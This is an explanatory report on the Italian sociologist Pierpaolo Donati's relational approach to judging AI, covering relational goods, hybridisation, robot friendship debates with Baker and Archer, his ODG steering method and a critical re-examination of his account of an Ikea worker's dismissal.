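# Pierpaolo Donati's proposals for governing AI: relational ethics and Catholic social thought

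## Who is Pierpaolo Donati, and why does he judge AI by human relations?

Pierpaolo Donati (born 1946) is an Italian sociologist and a professor at the University of Bologna. He is a former president of the Italian Sociological Association and a member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a body of scholars attached to the Vatican. He founded a school of thought called relational sociology and has more than 800 publications. He turned to artificial intelligence late, after he had developed his theory of society.

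In a 2021 chapter, *Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations*, Donati starts from a French debate about robots in the care of the elderly, which ended with the question of whether technology can produce a human relationship. He asks how machines interact with people, how this affects the relations between those people, and what kind of society results. Whether a robot can be human in itself interests him little. If a care robot were introduced, Donati would look at what happens between the patient, the nurse and the family, while an engineer might ask whether it lifts the patient safely and a philosopher whether it has a mind.

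Donati judges AI by human relations because of his general theory, which he traces in a 2017 outline to his works of 1983 and 1991. In his 2021 monograph *Transcending Modernity with Relational Thinking*, he writes that society does not have relations but is relations. On this view, a family is more than the sum of its members, but it is not a system standing above them. When people deal with one another over time, something forms between them that has its own structure and effects. Donati calls this an emergent effect and compares it with the word "association", which means both the act of joining and the resulting body.

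He also disagrees with sociologists he calls relationists, who reduce persons to flows of interaction. Donati considers persons and relations equally basic. If persons were nothing more than their relations, he argues, technologies that replaced the relations could replace the persons too.

Donati wrote *The Relational Subject* (2015) with the British sociologist Margaret Archer. A relational subject is someone who can form a "we" with others and who has reflexivity, the ability to think about oneself and one's relations and act on those thoughts. For Archer, personal reflexivity, a person's inner conversation, links individuals to social structure, while for Donati the link is reflexivity about the relation itself. His main texts on AI, published between 2019 and 2024, apply these ideas to digital technology.

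### Relational goods and relational evils

A relational good exists only in a relation, and the people in that relation produce and enjoy it together. In *Relational Goods and Their Subjects*, Donati (2014) gives the examples of trust between families who help each other through difficulties, a cooperative climate in a company and the feeling of safety among neighbours. He wanted a name for goods that the usual division into private and public leaves out. Parents provide such a good when they set up a nursery in rooms lent by the municipality, run it themselves and open it to other children. Nobody owns the parents' cooperation, and neither money nor a law can create it.

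In 2019 Donati set out the theory in an article, "Discovering the Relational Goods", and in an Italian book with almost the same title, *Scoprire i beni relazionali*. The philosopher Antonio Malo reviewed the book. It sets three conditions, as Malo (2022), in *Società, persona e relazione*, reports, and they return in Donati's monograph:

1. The relation must be good in itself, in its goal, its means, its guiding norm and the value it embodies. Good feelings or intentions in the participants are not enough.
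2. The relation must bring a benefit to each participant.
3. The participants could not obtain that benefit in any other way, that is, without the "we" they form.

A mafia clan may benefit all its members and give them things they could not get elsewhere, but Donati does not count it as a source of relational goods because its aims and methods are bad. The example also shows a limit of the definition, since judging the clan's aims requires a standard from outside the three conditions.

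The 2014 article adds requirements for the people involved. They must take part with a personal and social identity, not anonymously, and care about each other for more than instrumental reasons. They must also give and receive in turn, share fully in producing and enjoying the good, build the relation over time, and reflect on it. A moment of mutual kindness at a shop counter does not qualify. The participants need not all know one another directly, because Donati also counts "secondary" relational goods, which arise among people who belong to the same association.

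Relational evils are harms that arise from the way a relation works, whatever the people in it intend. Donati mentions welfare policies that aim to help the poor but trap them in poverty, and associations whose members trust each other less the more they take part. Such harms can also arise between two people. Suppose a woman hides her troubles from a friend so as not to burden him. He takes her silence for a wish to be left alone and tactfully calls less often. A year later neither confides in the other, though both acted from kindness. Donati (2019) holds in *Social life and the enigma of the relationship* that when a friendship goes wrong, the conduct of the two friends is at stake, but so is what is "between us", which goes beyond anyone's intentions.

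An individualist could explain the same story without treating the relation as something extra, by saying that each friend held a false belief about the other and acted sensibly on it. Donati distinguishes his view from the theory that intended actions have unintended consequences. He says the outcome depends on the kind of relation in which people act. The same reticence between two colleagues would probably do them little harm. This is a fair point, but it does not prove that a relation exists over and above the expectations two people have of each other. The dispute matters less for judging technology, because on either account the good intentions of designers and users do not determine whether harm occurs, and one has to look at how people deal with one another.

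Donati also claims, without giving counts, that relational evils are much more probable than relational goods, because a relation must unite people while preserving their differences.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum coined the term "relational goods" in 1986, according to *New Insights into Relational Goods* (Donati and Calvo, 2014). Donati, the economist Benedetto Gui and the political scientist Carole Uhlaner developed it at about the same time. Uhlaner wanted to explain why people take part in politics when a single vote hardly affects the result. In 1989 she argued that rational individuals also pursue goods that nobody can acquire alone and that arise from acting together with particular people. Gui defines a relational good as a special encounter in which people exchange goods with fellow-feeling for each other.

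Donati objects that Uhlaner and Gui both assess the relation by what individuals feel or gain. For him, the friendship itself is the good, and the pleasure it brings is a consequence. He is somewhat hard on Uhlaner when he accuses her of treating relational goods as public goods. She does class them as a subset of local public goods, but in the passage he quotes she also writes that, unlike standard public goods, people can share them only with some others. Donati and Calvo credit her with clarifying the distinction in their introduction to a later article of hers.

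Donati says outright that no relational good can exist between a human and a robot. If such a good were a feeling, a machine that reliably produced the feeling would supply it, but his definition rules this out. The comfort that a lonely person finds in a talking machine may be worth having, but it would be a different kind of good.

### How hybridisation works

Machines can still change the relations between people. Donati calls this process hybridisation, the mixing of digital machines, their ways of operating and human elements in social practices. He treats it as a case of morphogenesis, the process by which social structure, culture and human action change one another over time. Structure here means the network of positions people occupy, and culture includes the ideas, languages and programs they use.

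Donati divides the cycle into eight points in time, T1 to T8. One of his starting points is a robot that enters a factory or a school class. Suppose it is a class:

- At T1 the robot's arrival changes the network of positions, since the room now has a second source of answers and corrections.
- Between T2 and T3 pupils, teacher and robot interact.
- By T4 a structural hybrid has emerged, say a division of labour in which the robot drills vocabulary and the teacher settles quarrels.
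- At T5 the pupils, having adapted to this arrangement, begin to see themselves and their learning partly in the software's terms.
- Between T6 and T7 they carry this into their dealings with others.
- At T8 a cultural hybrid exists, perhaps a shared expectation that help should come at once, and it conditions what the pupils do in the next cycle.

The process can also begin in culture. When people adopt a new program, they communicate differently, then behave differently, and their behavior changes the positions they hold towards one another.

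How far hybridisation goes depends on how people respond. Donati writes that some identify with the machine's code, like those who mistake their Facebook profile for themselves, while others use the machine as a simple tool. More critical users keep asking what the interaction is for, and change it to get a more satisfying relationship. Some people become so absorbed in routine that they stop reflecting, and others mix digital and face-to-face habits haphazardly. Some relations are not hybridised at all. Donati mentions families of elderly people who use no digital technology, and volunteers who look after the poor without it.

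The scheme is hard to refute because it allows so many possible responses that almost any result fits, from harmony between a person's role and identity to open conflict between them. It helps a researcher decide what to examine and in what order, but it predicts rather little.

In the chapter, Donati also wrongly describes the internet as a "quantum network" that transmits information with qubits, the units of quantum computing. He concludes that online relations follow the postulates of quantum physics and "dematerialise" the natural world. The internet carries ordinary bits, as electrical, optical and radio signals, and Donati himself describes the digital code as binary sequences of 0 and 1 a few pages earlier. The monograph repeats the passage, with a note on the political scientist Alexander Wendt's theory that consciousness is a quantum phenomenon. Whether or not that theory is right,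 it has no bearing on how the internet works.

Donati's cycle does not depend on the qubits, because a robot changes the positions in a classroom whatever the physics of its network connection. Dematerialisation also still holds in an everyday sense, since people online deal with each other without being bodily present. But the suggestion that physics itself separates virtual relations from natural ones fails. Donati calls dematerialisation the most relevant thing in his diagram of the cycle, so the mistake is more than a matter of wording, but he can drop the claim about physics and keep the diagram.

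In *Being Human in a Virtual Society* (2024), Donati calls the human being augmented by digital technology the "Humanted", a contraction of "human augmented". He does not think that one can assess augmentation by looking at the individual alone. In the 2021 chapter he criticises the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker for discussing devices that make someone "more than normal" while leaving out their effects on the social order. In the 2024 book he allows that today's technological society may turn out to be a more advanced humanism, and he judges a technology by the human relationships it assumes and produces.

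### The Digital Technological Matrix

Donati sees something larger behind each robot or program. He calls it the Digital Technological Matrix (DTM), a name he illustrates with the 1999 film *The Matrix*. He defines the DTM culturally as the worldwide symbolic code (a set of symbols, with rules for using them to interpret the world) from which people create digital artefacts that mediate human relations or make them superfluous, and structurally as the whole complex of digital technologies. He believes this code tends to replace what he calls theological matrices, the religious and moral outlooks that ordered earlier societies.

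Donati explains how one code could do this by comparing it to money. Sociologists in the tradition of Talcott Parsons treat money, power, influence and commitment to values as media through which people coordinate their actions. Donati argues that in modern society the other three became subordinate to money, which he calls the "G.O.D.", or generator of diversity, of that society. He says that the digital code now holds the same place and subordinates the symbols people use to tell life from death, justice from injustice and good from bad.

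The comparison between the digital code and money is suggestive but leaves out a step. Prices rank goods by how expensive they are, whereas digital encoding by itself ranks nothing. A court's judgment means the same on a server as on paper. Ranking begins when somebody writes a program with an objective and gives its output authority over a decision. If the digital code does come to dominate, it will be because firms, states and other institutions make such choices, which the analogy with money does little to explain.

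Donati argues that the digital matrix tends to become dominant, though he calls this a trend and grants that several cultural matrices coexist in every society and may come into sharper conflict. His main argument is that any matrix expressing a vision of humanity's ultimate ends has an intrinsic propensity to dominate, as the culture of modernity did when it pushed traditional cultures to the margins. This is a general argument that relies on an analogy with one precedent. To show what the digital matrix's own values are, he points to the writers Yuval Noah Harari and Luciano Floridi, but two authors' visions of the future are poor evidence of what a society believes.

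The chapter's list of empirical claims is short and concerns hybridisation more than dominance. It opens with the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield's suggestion that short messages and computer games, as they displace reading, threaten the brain's make-up and social structures. The later items are asserted without data, for instance that people's sense of self changes and that digital relations remove the randomness that makes life interesting. Elsewhere Donati cites a more solid study, in which Laaser and Bolton (2017) found that electronic performance monitoring in British bank branches made relations between co-workers more detached and more prone to conflict. This supports the view that digital management can damage relations at work, but it does not show one cultural code displacing the others.

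Defining the DTM as both a code and all the technologies built on it adds to the problem, because every new device then seems to confirm that the code is gaining ground, even where people still judge by their earlier standards. A real test would compare cases in which courts, schools or families gave up their own criteria for those of a digital system with cases in which they did not. Donati reports no such comparison, so the dominance of the DTM is best read as a hypothesis. His approach to particular technologies needs only the more modest claim that a given machine changes the relations between given people, which a researcher can check in a bank branch or a care home.

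## How does Donati tell a humanising use of AI from a dehumanising one?

Donati (2019), in *The dream of transcending the human through the digital matrix*, proposes that technologies meant to carry humanity beyond its natural limits should be judged by the human relations they assume and produce. A humanising technology supports arrangements that make relations between people more ethical and empathetic, while a dehumanising one encourages relationships that he calls "empty of human sense". In his 2021 chapter, Donati puts the criterion in terms of relational goods and relational evils, and adds that technologies should enrich social relations without completely absorbing or replacing them.

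Donati does not explain what it means for a technology to assume a relation, but an alarm for elderly people who live alone can illustrate it. If the alarm calls the owner's daughter after a fall, its designers have assumed that a family member will come, whereas if it calls a paid response centre, they have assumed that nobody nearby will. The second assumption may be right for a particular owner. But the alarm may also help cause the isolation its designers assumed, if the neighbours stop looking in once they know that a centre is on duty.

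Donati admits that the concept of dehumanisation lacks a systematic theory. He uses the word to mean the denial of characteristics that are unique to human beings or that make up human nature, and he locates these characteristics more in the relations between people than within individuals. He writes that a person goes beyond herself only in her relations with others, not in a single action, however much a device augments her. A stronger arm or a better memory is therefore not humanising in itself. A deaf man may use a hearing aid to rejoin his family's conversations or to listen to the radio alone, and the product's specification doesn't show which he will do.

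### Five ways of relating to a care robot

The effect of a machine depends partly on its user's reflexivity, and Donati distinguishes five modes of reflexivity. He never applies them to the care robots at the start of his chapter, so the following example is this report's own illustration. Rosa is 84 and lives in a care home, where a robot reminds her to take her medicine, helps her out of her chair and talks with her. A nurse also looks after her, and her daughter visits on Sundays.

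- **Dependent reflexivity.** Rosa thinks about herself in the machine's terms. When her daughter asks how she is, she gives the sleep score that the robot announced that morning. Donati says that such a person "connects" to the machine, which for him is not a social relationship.
- **Autonomous reflexivity.** Rosa treats the robot as a tool, much like her walking frame. She lets it lift her and remind her, and takes her worries to the nurse.
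- **Critical reflexivity**, which Donati also calls meta-reflexivity. Rosa notices that her daughter leaves earlier now that the robot reads her letters aloud. She asks her daughter to read them again and keeps the robot for the medicine. If that arrangement disappoints her, she will change it too.
- **Impeded reflexivity.** The robot's prompts fill the day, and Rosa follows them from breakfast to bedtime. She no longer asks herself whether she would rather eat with her neighbour.
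- **Fractured reflexivity.** Rosa confides sometimes in the robot and sometimes in the nurse, without any settled idea of what each is for. One evening she tells the robot about a pain in her chest and believes that she has told the nurse.

The robot is the same in all five cases, so Donati would not judge it on its own. But the modes are not themselves judgments of whether its use is humanising. In the autonomous mode, Rosa keeps her own judgment, but her daughter may still visit less often because she thinks the robot is company enough. Rosa does what Donati's criterion requires only in the critical mode, where she watches what happens to her relations and acts on it.

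Some of the modes can be hard to tell apart. Donati describes both dependent and impeded reflexivity as identification with the machine, with its code in the first case and through an absorbing routine in the second. A researcher who saw Rosa obey every prompt would have to ask her how she thinks about it to know which mode it was.

The researcher could not ask many care home residents about their relations. A person with advanced dementia is among the most likely users of such a robot, and she may be unable to monitor her relations at all. Donati partly answers this problem by saying that hybridisation also depends on how the surrounding network or organisation reflects on itself. The nurse and the daughter would then have to notice the shorter visits on Rosa's behalf. The quality of the care home therefore matters at least as much as Rosa's own attitude, though the five modes describe only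 the attitude.

### Can a person and a robot create a relational good together?

So far the robot has only affected relations between people. Rosa might say that the robot is also her friend. Donati replies that she is mistaken, because a human being and a robot cannot produce a relational good. He gives the argument in a few sentences scattered over the chapter, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A relational good requires participants who can form a "we" and who can reflect both on themselves and on their relation.
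2. A relation supervenes on those whom it connects.
3. A robot differs ontologically from a human being, that is, in the kind of thing it is, because its mind and the union of its mind and body are different.
4. The relation between a human and a robot therefore differs ontologically from a relation between humans.
5. So no relational good can arise between a human and a robot.

Supervenience is a philosopher's term for a kind of dependence. Donati uses the definition in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which says that properties of type A supervene on properties of type B if two things cannot differ in A without also differing in B. For example, the total of a restaurant bill supervenes on the prices of the dishes, because two bills with all the same prices must have the same total. But two tables can order different dishes and still owe the same amount.

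Likewise, if relations supervene on the people or things related, then two relations can differ only if those related differ. Donati needs the converse, that any difference between those related makes the relation different, and this does not follow. In a note he adds that the human–robot relation would be equivalent to a human one if the robot were human. Supervenience supports this, provided that the robot were like a human in every respect that matters. To exclude robots, however, he would have to show that the relations could be equivalent *only* if the robot were human.

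Even if step 4 were sound, step 5 would need further support. A friendship between two old soldiers differs from one between a grandmother and a child, but both can be friendships. To provide that support, Donati has to name something that a relational good requires and a robot lacks.

Borrowing from Mathias Tistelgren, Donati says that friends enter a friendship freely, owe each other moral respect and need a sense of themselves as persons. On this argument, no robot has these capacities today, and robots may never have them. Together with the first premise, this is a respectable case against friendship with existing robots, and it does not need supervenience. But it depends on which capacities robots have, so in principle it could fail for a future robot that had them.

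Donati sometimes wants a stronger conclusion. In the 2019 article he says that a machine can *never* configure a relation so that those in it share something essential while their differences flourish. He maintains that the link between organism and reflexivity in a human being has no functional equivalent in any machine. This would exclude robots permanently, but he asserts it more than he argues for it. In 2021 he writes that there "cannot" be a relational good between humans and robots, yet finds it merely "unlikely" that they will ever be friends. These statements conflict because friendship is one of his standard examples of a relational good, so if such goods are impossible with a robot, friendship is too.

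Donati also accepts, quoting Cappuccio and colleagues, that social robots can form "quasi-social relationships" with their users as "pseudo-persons". This weakens his position less than it may seem to. In a thesis, Hornsby defends a similar notion of "quasi-friendship", where "quasi" means apparently but not really. People can exchange gifts and affectionate words with a robot and imagine that the conditions of friendship are met. Hornsby thinks these bonds matter ethically even though they are not friendships, and distinguishes users who are deluded about them from users who are playing a game.

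That distinction would be useful to Donati, who says the puzzles in our relations with robots are games, not the stakes of serious life. Rosa may know she is playing. But if she believes the robot misses her when she sleeps, her carers have reason to worry, even if she is content.

### Baker and Archer on persons that are not human

Donati opposes two thinkers who do not think that a person must be human. One of them, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, holds that having a first-person perspective makes something a person. In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, she explains this as the capacity to think of oneself as oneself, without the help of a name or a description. An early paper of hers illustrates the idea with a millionaire, J. Johnson, who loses his memory after a kidnapping and later reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson. He believes that J. Johnson is rich,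 but not that he himself is rich. However much he learns about J. Johnson, he will not form the second belief until he realises that he is the man in question.

Bronze constitutes a statue but is not identical with it, and Baker argues in *Beyond the Cartesian Self* that a body constitutes a person in the same way. On her view, the body could be made of silicon if it supported the same capacities. Donati objects that this splits body and mind as Descartes did and leads to treating smart robots as "electronic persons". He calls her account "a-relational", partly because she ignores the role of social relations in a person's inner life.

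The charge is largely unfair. In the same paper Baker argues against Descartes that persons are necessarily embodied and have no separate inner selves, and that nobody could be a person alone. To think of myself as myself, I need a concept of myself, which I can have only if I also have many ordinary concepts such as "toy" or "apple". Having those concepts requires a public language, since otherwise nothing would settle whether I was using a word correctly, and I can learn a language only if other people correct me. Baker repeats the argument in *Human Persons as Social Entities*, which Donati lists among his references. Manninen reports in *On the Impossibility of Solitary Persons* that Baker counted the relational character of the first-person perspective among her most controversial claims, but thinks the claim is flawed.

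Baker did not attribute personhood to machines either. In *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981), she argued that agents must be able to form intentions, which requires a first-person perspective that computers lack. On her view, a computer that prints the word "I" shows no more self-consciousness than one that prints "pain" shows feeling. She did not claim that people could never be justified in ascribing such a perspective to a machine.

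Baker and Donati still disagree about what sustains a person. Baker holds that someone needs other people to become a person, but that her first-person perspective and some suitable body then keep her in existence. Donati thinks relations continue to make up the person throughout her life. He grants that future robots might behave as if they thought in the first person, but denies that this would be enough to make them persons. In his view, a human person also reflects on her relations themselves and judges them good or bad.

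Margaret Archer, Donati's co-author on *The Relational Subject*, is harder for Donati to answer because she starts from his own concepts. In her chapter of the 2021 Vatican volume that also contains his, Archer defines friendship by the relational goods and evils it generates, above all trust. She then imagines a medical researcher, Homer, who receives a robot called Ali to help him study a lethal tumour. At first Ali only searches large sets of data. When the two conclude that they also need qualitative evidence, Ali identifies suitable software, and later adapts its own programming to the work. They come to rely on each other, and neither could take away a share of what they have built without destroying it. Archer says that an AI might acquire its "I" from a "we" of this kind, whereas in a child the "I" comes first.

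She also tries to remove three obstacles:

- Machines may lack a moral sense, but modern societies increasingly coordinate people through regulations, which they can obey by weighing up the fines, without any guilt.
- Machines may lack emotions, but people look after many things without emotion, such as a stock of spare light bulbs, and many who wept over a photograph of a dead child on an Aegean beach did nothing for asylum seekers.
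- Machines may seem to lack consciousness, but Archer understands self-consciousness as an inner conversation, and a machine that uses language can both speak and listen.

Archer's examples about morality and emotion do not prove enough to support her argument. They show that a machine could obey rules and attend to a task, but Rosa would hardly call someone a friend who looked after her the way people look after light bulbs. Archer's argument about consciousness is more serious, but it works only if being conscious consists entirely of having an inner conversation, which many of her opponents would deny. The sociologist Porpora objects that, even in a thought experiment, the friendship depends on the AI becoming a person. Archer expects the AI to become a person through the joint work, so the story of Homer and Ali illustrates her view but does not establish it.

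Donati wrote in 2019 that Archer accepts that robots could have a first-person perspective, believes that they can be our friends and wants them to have human and citizenship rights. The first two claims are accurate, but the third slightly overstates her position in the published chapter. There she lists rights that European proposals leave out, such as holding a passport and standing for election. She clearly regards their absence as a failing, but does not argue for each of them.

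Donati is less fair to Archer when he groups her with those who count as a person any mind capable of *individual* reflexivity. Archer rejects what she calls "robotic individualism" and bases her argument on the human-robot pair. Donati was responding to her conference paper and an earlier chapter, and the printed version of the paper may have gone further. His 2021 chapter does not discuss her argument about friendship.

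Donati replies to both Baker and Archer that relations between humans have qualities and effects that nothing else can replace. When a child calls a robot his best friend, Donati sees exchanges that may be useful and satisfying to the child. In his view, calling them friendship would reduce a relationship to communication, even though communication gets its meaning from the kind of relationship it takes place in, which depends on who is taking part.

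The last step assumes that Ali is the wrong kind of participant, which Archer denies. Donati's own definition gives him a better reply, because it requires participants to care about each other for more than instrumental reasons. In Archer's story, Ali wants to help Homer, on whose project its "employment" depends, and has no concern for the patients. Whether this is friendship depends on whether we judge it by what the two produce or by how they care for each other. Archer has not yet described a friendship by the second standard, which seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by the word.

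The criterion applies either way, because it concerns relations between people. *Personhood in the digital realm* (Ábrahám, 2025) quotes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's warning that attention to relations between humans and technology can make us overlook how technologies mediate relations between humans. The dispute does matter for someone who has nobody else. Archer imagines robot carers that never tire of an old person's stories and remind her of names she has forgotten. If Rosa had no daughter and no friends, Archer could count her bond with such a robot as a good of the highest kind. Donati could call it useful and satisfying, but he could say little more using his criterion, because Rosa would have hardly any human relations for the robot to improve or damage.

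### Can the criterion be measured?

Researchers could check much of this. Before the robot arrives, they could record how often Rosa's daughter visits, what the two do together, whom Rosa confides in, and whether she and the nurse trust each other. They could record the same things some months later and compare the results with those from similar homes without a robot. They would have to question everyone involved, because a relational good must benefit each participant. If Rosa is happier but her daughter feels no longer needed, averaging their answers would hide the problem.

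Counting visits would not be enough either. The daughter might come less often but spend the time talking, now that she no longer has to lift her mother, or she might come just as often and look at her phone while the robot talks to her mother. Studying the relations that a technology assumes requires a different approach, which could begin with whom the robot alerts, whose instructions it follows and which tasks its makers expect the family to keep doing.

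Loneliness is an obvious thing to measure, and in 2025 Fang and colleagues, of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a randomised trial of chatbot use and loneliness. Donati's main texts on AI predate the trial and do not cite it, so anyone who uses such a trial to assess his criterion is applying an outside test. Random assignment helps because lonely people may be more inclined to talk to a chatbot in the first place, and a simple comparison of heavy and light users cannot separate that tendency from the chatbot's effects. But it helps only with what the researchers assign at random. If they assign the type of chatbot but let people decide how long to use it, a link between heavier use and loneliness could still arise because lonelier people choose to use it more.

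Loneliness is also a feeling that one person reports, whereas Donati insists that a relational good is more than a feeling. A chatbot user might feel less lonely while her friends see less of her. Or she might spend a month beginning to repair a quarrel with her sister, with the chatbot's advice, and feel no better. A trial closer to his criterion would include the friends and the sister, and follow them long enough to see whether the changes last.

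Part of the criterion still could not be measured. If the robot made Rosa's family calmer because she had stopped contradicting her daughter, researchers could document the calm and the silence accurately and still disagree about whether the relation had improved. Donati requires that a relation be good in its aims and in the value it embodies, so somebody must judge which changes count as improvements before researchers can test whether the robot caused them.

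## What does Donati ask of designers, employers and regulators?

Donati wants designers to develop technology together with its users, and employers to supervise their algorithms. He also thinks regulators need more than lists of ethical principles. These demands follow from a choice he sees among three futures, each with its own kind of morphogenesis.

### Three scenarios

In the adaptive scenario, society has no goal for its technology. People adopt what is useful, learn by trial and error what goes wrong, and find ways to limit the damage, which Donati calls harm reduction. In the turbulent scenario, people welcome every mixture of human and machine as progress. They treat robots as persons and rebuild human bodies as machines, with no prior norm to limit what they do. Donati favours the relationally steered scenario, in which society distinguishes humanising from dehumanising uses of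 technology and configures it to support relational goods.

Suppose three schools introduce a homework program. The adaptive school blocks it during exams after some pupils cheat, and limits its hours when parents complain. The turbulent school lets any pupil who prefers the program use it in place of classmates. The school that steers notices that pupils who used to phone each other for help now ask the program, and gets the developer to make the program refer a stuck pupil to a classmate who has just solved the same problem.

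Donati gives little argument for preferring steering to harm reduction. He concedes that steering is much harder, but says it is possible and leads to the good life. His theory offers a better reason, which is that removing relational evils does not by itself create relational goods. The adaptive school could stop all the cheating and still have pupils who never help one another. It also acts only after harm appears, when a habit of mutual help may be hard to restore.

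Harm reduction has an advantage that Donati doesn't mention. People who disagree about the good life can often agree that a particular injury is bad, whereas steering technology requires some agreement about which relations deserve support. The three scenarios also describe attitudes to technology better than they describe policies. A regulator could both reduce harm and steer, since relational evils are harms too.

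### Designing together, and using the labour saved

Donati says steering requires producers and consumers to be "co-producers and partners in the design and use of technologies". He does not say what should happen when the partners disagree. The word "consumers" is also a problem, because the care home, not the resident, buys the robot, and the employer, not the staff, buys the scheduling software. A developer could consult every customer closely without ever meeting the residents or staff.

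Italian trade unions have made a more definite demand, that platforms' algorithms be subject to collective bargaining. Susanna Camusso, a former leader of the union confederation CGIL, made it at a conference around 2018, according to VareseNews' *Il giudice dà ragione al rider, l'algoritmo è discriminatorio* (2021). Bargaining gives workers some power to refuse, since they can strike, whereas a partner in design may only be able to persuade.

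Donati also hopes that automation will free people to work in education, health, social assistance and culture. He accepts that technology causes unemployment, but thinks it frees energy for jobs in which care or creativity matters most. *The digital transformation of work*, a paper that builds on his sociology, similarly suggests that technology may encourage a more relational and less transactional work culture, while treating unemployment, insecurity and surveillance as real threats.

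For labour saved in a warehouse to move to a care home, somebody has to pay for the new post, and the warehouse worker has to be able and willing to fill it. The firm that automates keeps the savings unless taxes or wage agreements redistribute them, while much care and teaching depends on public budgets. In September 2025 a Rome court upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer after her firm's marketing manager had used generative AI to take over her work. Her dismissal freed her labour for other uses, but the court's decision did not direct it towards care or culture.

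### Relational steering step by step

Donati calls his method for relational steering ODG, after its three steps of observation, diagnosis and guidance. It is older than his interest in AI. He refers readers to a book of 1991 for the details, and his monograph presents it first as a method for welfare professionals:

1. **Relational observation** defines a problem as the product of a relational context. If a man is out of work, the professional looks at the relations that keep him there. Perhaps he knows nobody who hears about vacancies, and employers never advertise most of them.
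2. **Relational diagnosis** judges whether the effects of that context are satisfactory. Where AI is involved, this means judging whether it helps to produce relational goods or relational evils.
3. **Relational guidance** changes the situation. In welfare work, a team brings together everyone involved and lets them interact freely, but coordinates them so that they cooperate. Where AI is involved, guidance also means modifying the system so that people can master the context in which it works.

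Donati applies the method to a self-driving car. The car's AI observes the people and objects around it and calculates how their positions may change. It diagnoses a possible collision, then guides the situation towards safety and keeps the person in the driver's seat informed enough to intervene when something unpredictable happens.

The self-driving car example adds almost nothing to ordinary safety engineering. Engineers already divide self-driving software into perceiving the surroundings, predicting what others will do and planning a path. The "relationships" in the example are mostly distances and speeds, and a car does not build trust with a cyclist by avoiding her. In the example, the machine also performs all three steps, although Donati denies that machines can reflect on relations as people do.

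By Donati's own criterion, a relational study of driverless cars should start with how they change people's relationships, which collision statistics would not record. Suppose a man drives his elderly father to the hospital every week, and they talk on the way. A driverless taxi could end those conversations. It could also let the father visit a friend he has not seen since he gave up driving.

Donati's second example is a company. He says that those who organise production, distribution and sales should configure the AI to evaluate and regulate relations among producers, distributors and consumers. He does not give details, but a hypothetical case is a furniture maker whose ordering software changes its orders every night. Observation would trace the resulting quarrels to how the planners, a supplier and the shops deal with each other. Diagnosis might show that the supplier keeps calling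 in staff at weekends and no longer trusts the planners. As guidance, the company could fix each order two days ahead and let the supplier refuse later changes.

This goes beyond making the software's forecasts more accurate, but Donati gives different answers in different places about who may change the software. In welfare work everyone concerned takes part, with a team to coordinate them, while in the car the AI does nearly everything. In the company, managers configure the AI, the AI detects deviations, and the managers then follow a programme of guidance. He compares the participants to an orchestra or a sports team in a "non-hierarchical" structure, but orchestras usually have conductors, and the supplier cannot rewrite the furniture maker's software even if he diagnoses the problem well.

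Donati admits of his company example, "I do not know practical examples already in place." The closest he offers is the idea of distributed responsibility, shared by everyone who produces, distributes and uses a product. That might encourage people to cooperate, but it could also leave an injured person unable to find anyone who owes her compensation. He points to the journal *Relational Social Work* for his third scenario in general, so the practical experience behind it seems to come more from social work than from AI.

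Another difficulty with putting ODG into a company's software is that an AI must collect information about colleagues to evaluate how they get on, perhaps including who talks to whom and how quickly they reply. This could damage the working relations the system is meant to protect, as electronic monitoring did in the British bank branches. Donati does not say how much monitoring he would allow.

### Did an algorithm dismiss a mother at Ikea?

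Donati's main example of an algorithm that generates relational evils is from an Ikea store near Milan. He writes that on 21 November 2017 the algorithm dismissed Marica, a 39-year-old separated mother of two young children, one of them disabled. It had assigned her a 7 a.m. start, but she came at 9, as on her old shift, because she had to look after the children and take the disabled child to therapy. A manager had said he would consider her situation, "but the algorithm worked on its own and fired her". Donati adds that Ikea then refused to reconsider and later dismissed other workers for not complying with the algorithm.

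Press reports support much of this. According to The Local's *Ikea faces backlash in Italy after laying off single mother* (2017), Marica Ricutti had worked for Ikea for 17 years and said her managers had given her unwritten assurances about her hours. She received a warning in November and the dismissal letter on the 21st. In Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea Milano, mamma separata licenziata*, she says managers kept passing her from one to another until she decided to work the hours of her previous post. The letter cited one day when she arrived two hours late and another when she arrived two hours early.

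Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea, licenziati una madre con figlio disabile e padre* quotes a La Stampa report that an algorithm did set the shifts of Ikea's 6,500 employees in Italy every March and September, using customer flow, staff numbers and each department's needs. The report does not say that the algorithm dismissed anyone. The same article describes a second dismissal, of a father in Bari, but his union said he had overstayed a break by five minutes. In BBC's *Ikea in Italy row over sacked Milan single mum*, the union official Marco Beretta made the more modest point that innovations such as algorithms had made it harder to accommodate workers' individual circumstances.

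Ikea, however, said that Ricutti had chosen her own hours without telling her managers and had worked fewer than seven days a month in the previous eight months, the BBC reports. The Milan labour court twice found for the company. In the first ruling, quoted in Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea, giudice respinge ricorso mamma licenziata*, the judge found that Ikea had tried to meet her needs when the shifts changed in June 2017 by asking other coordinators to be flexible and accepting 15 of the 17 requests she called indispensable. The judge also found that she had set her own hours on two days, the first time without a specific family need, and had once closed her till at the busiest hour to take a break.

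The court confirmed the dismissal in November 2018 (ANSA, 2018). This time the judge stressed that Ricutti had insulted a superior, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Marica Ricutti, mamma con figlio disabile, licenziata. Giudice dà ragione a Ikea*. But the judge left each side to pay its own costs, partly because Ricutti had followed her old shifts on a union official's advice and had spoken while facing real difficulties at home and at work. The union still considered the dismissal disproportionate and announced an appeal.

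Donati is therefore wrong on the point he tells the story to make. Managers negotiated with Ricutti about her hours, and the company dismissed her and defended the decision in court. The algorithm may have made her hours harder to arrange, but even that is uncertain, because the change came in June and the algorithm set shifts in March and September. Donati could have known these facts, since both rulings came out more than two years before his chapter. He rightly calls the idea that an algorithm is a person "a convenient managerial fiction", but his own account treats the algorithm as the one who acts, which takes responsibility away from the managers.

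Donati draws a rule for employers from the Ikea case. He accepts that developers may one day build algorithms that take people's needs and relations into account, but says managers must always supervise the algorithms and deal personally with cases the algorithms cannot handle. Otherwise, he warns, companies will exploit and dismiss people, blame the algorithm and apologise, saying they had no choice. The rule is sensible and does not depend on the Ikea case. But managers at Ikea did deal with Ricutti's case personally, and she still lost her job. The rule covers who should decide, but not what a good decision would be.

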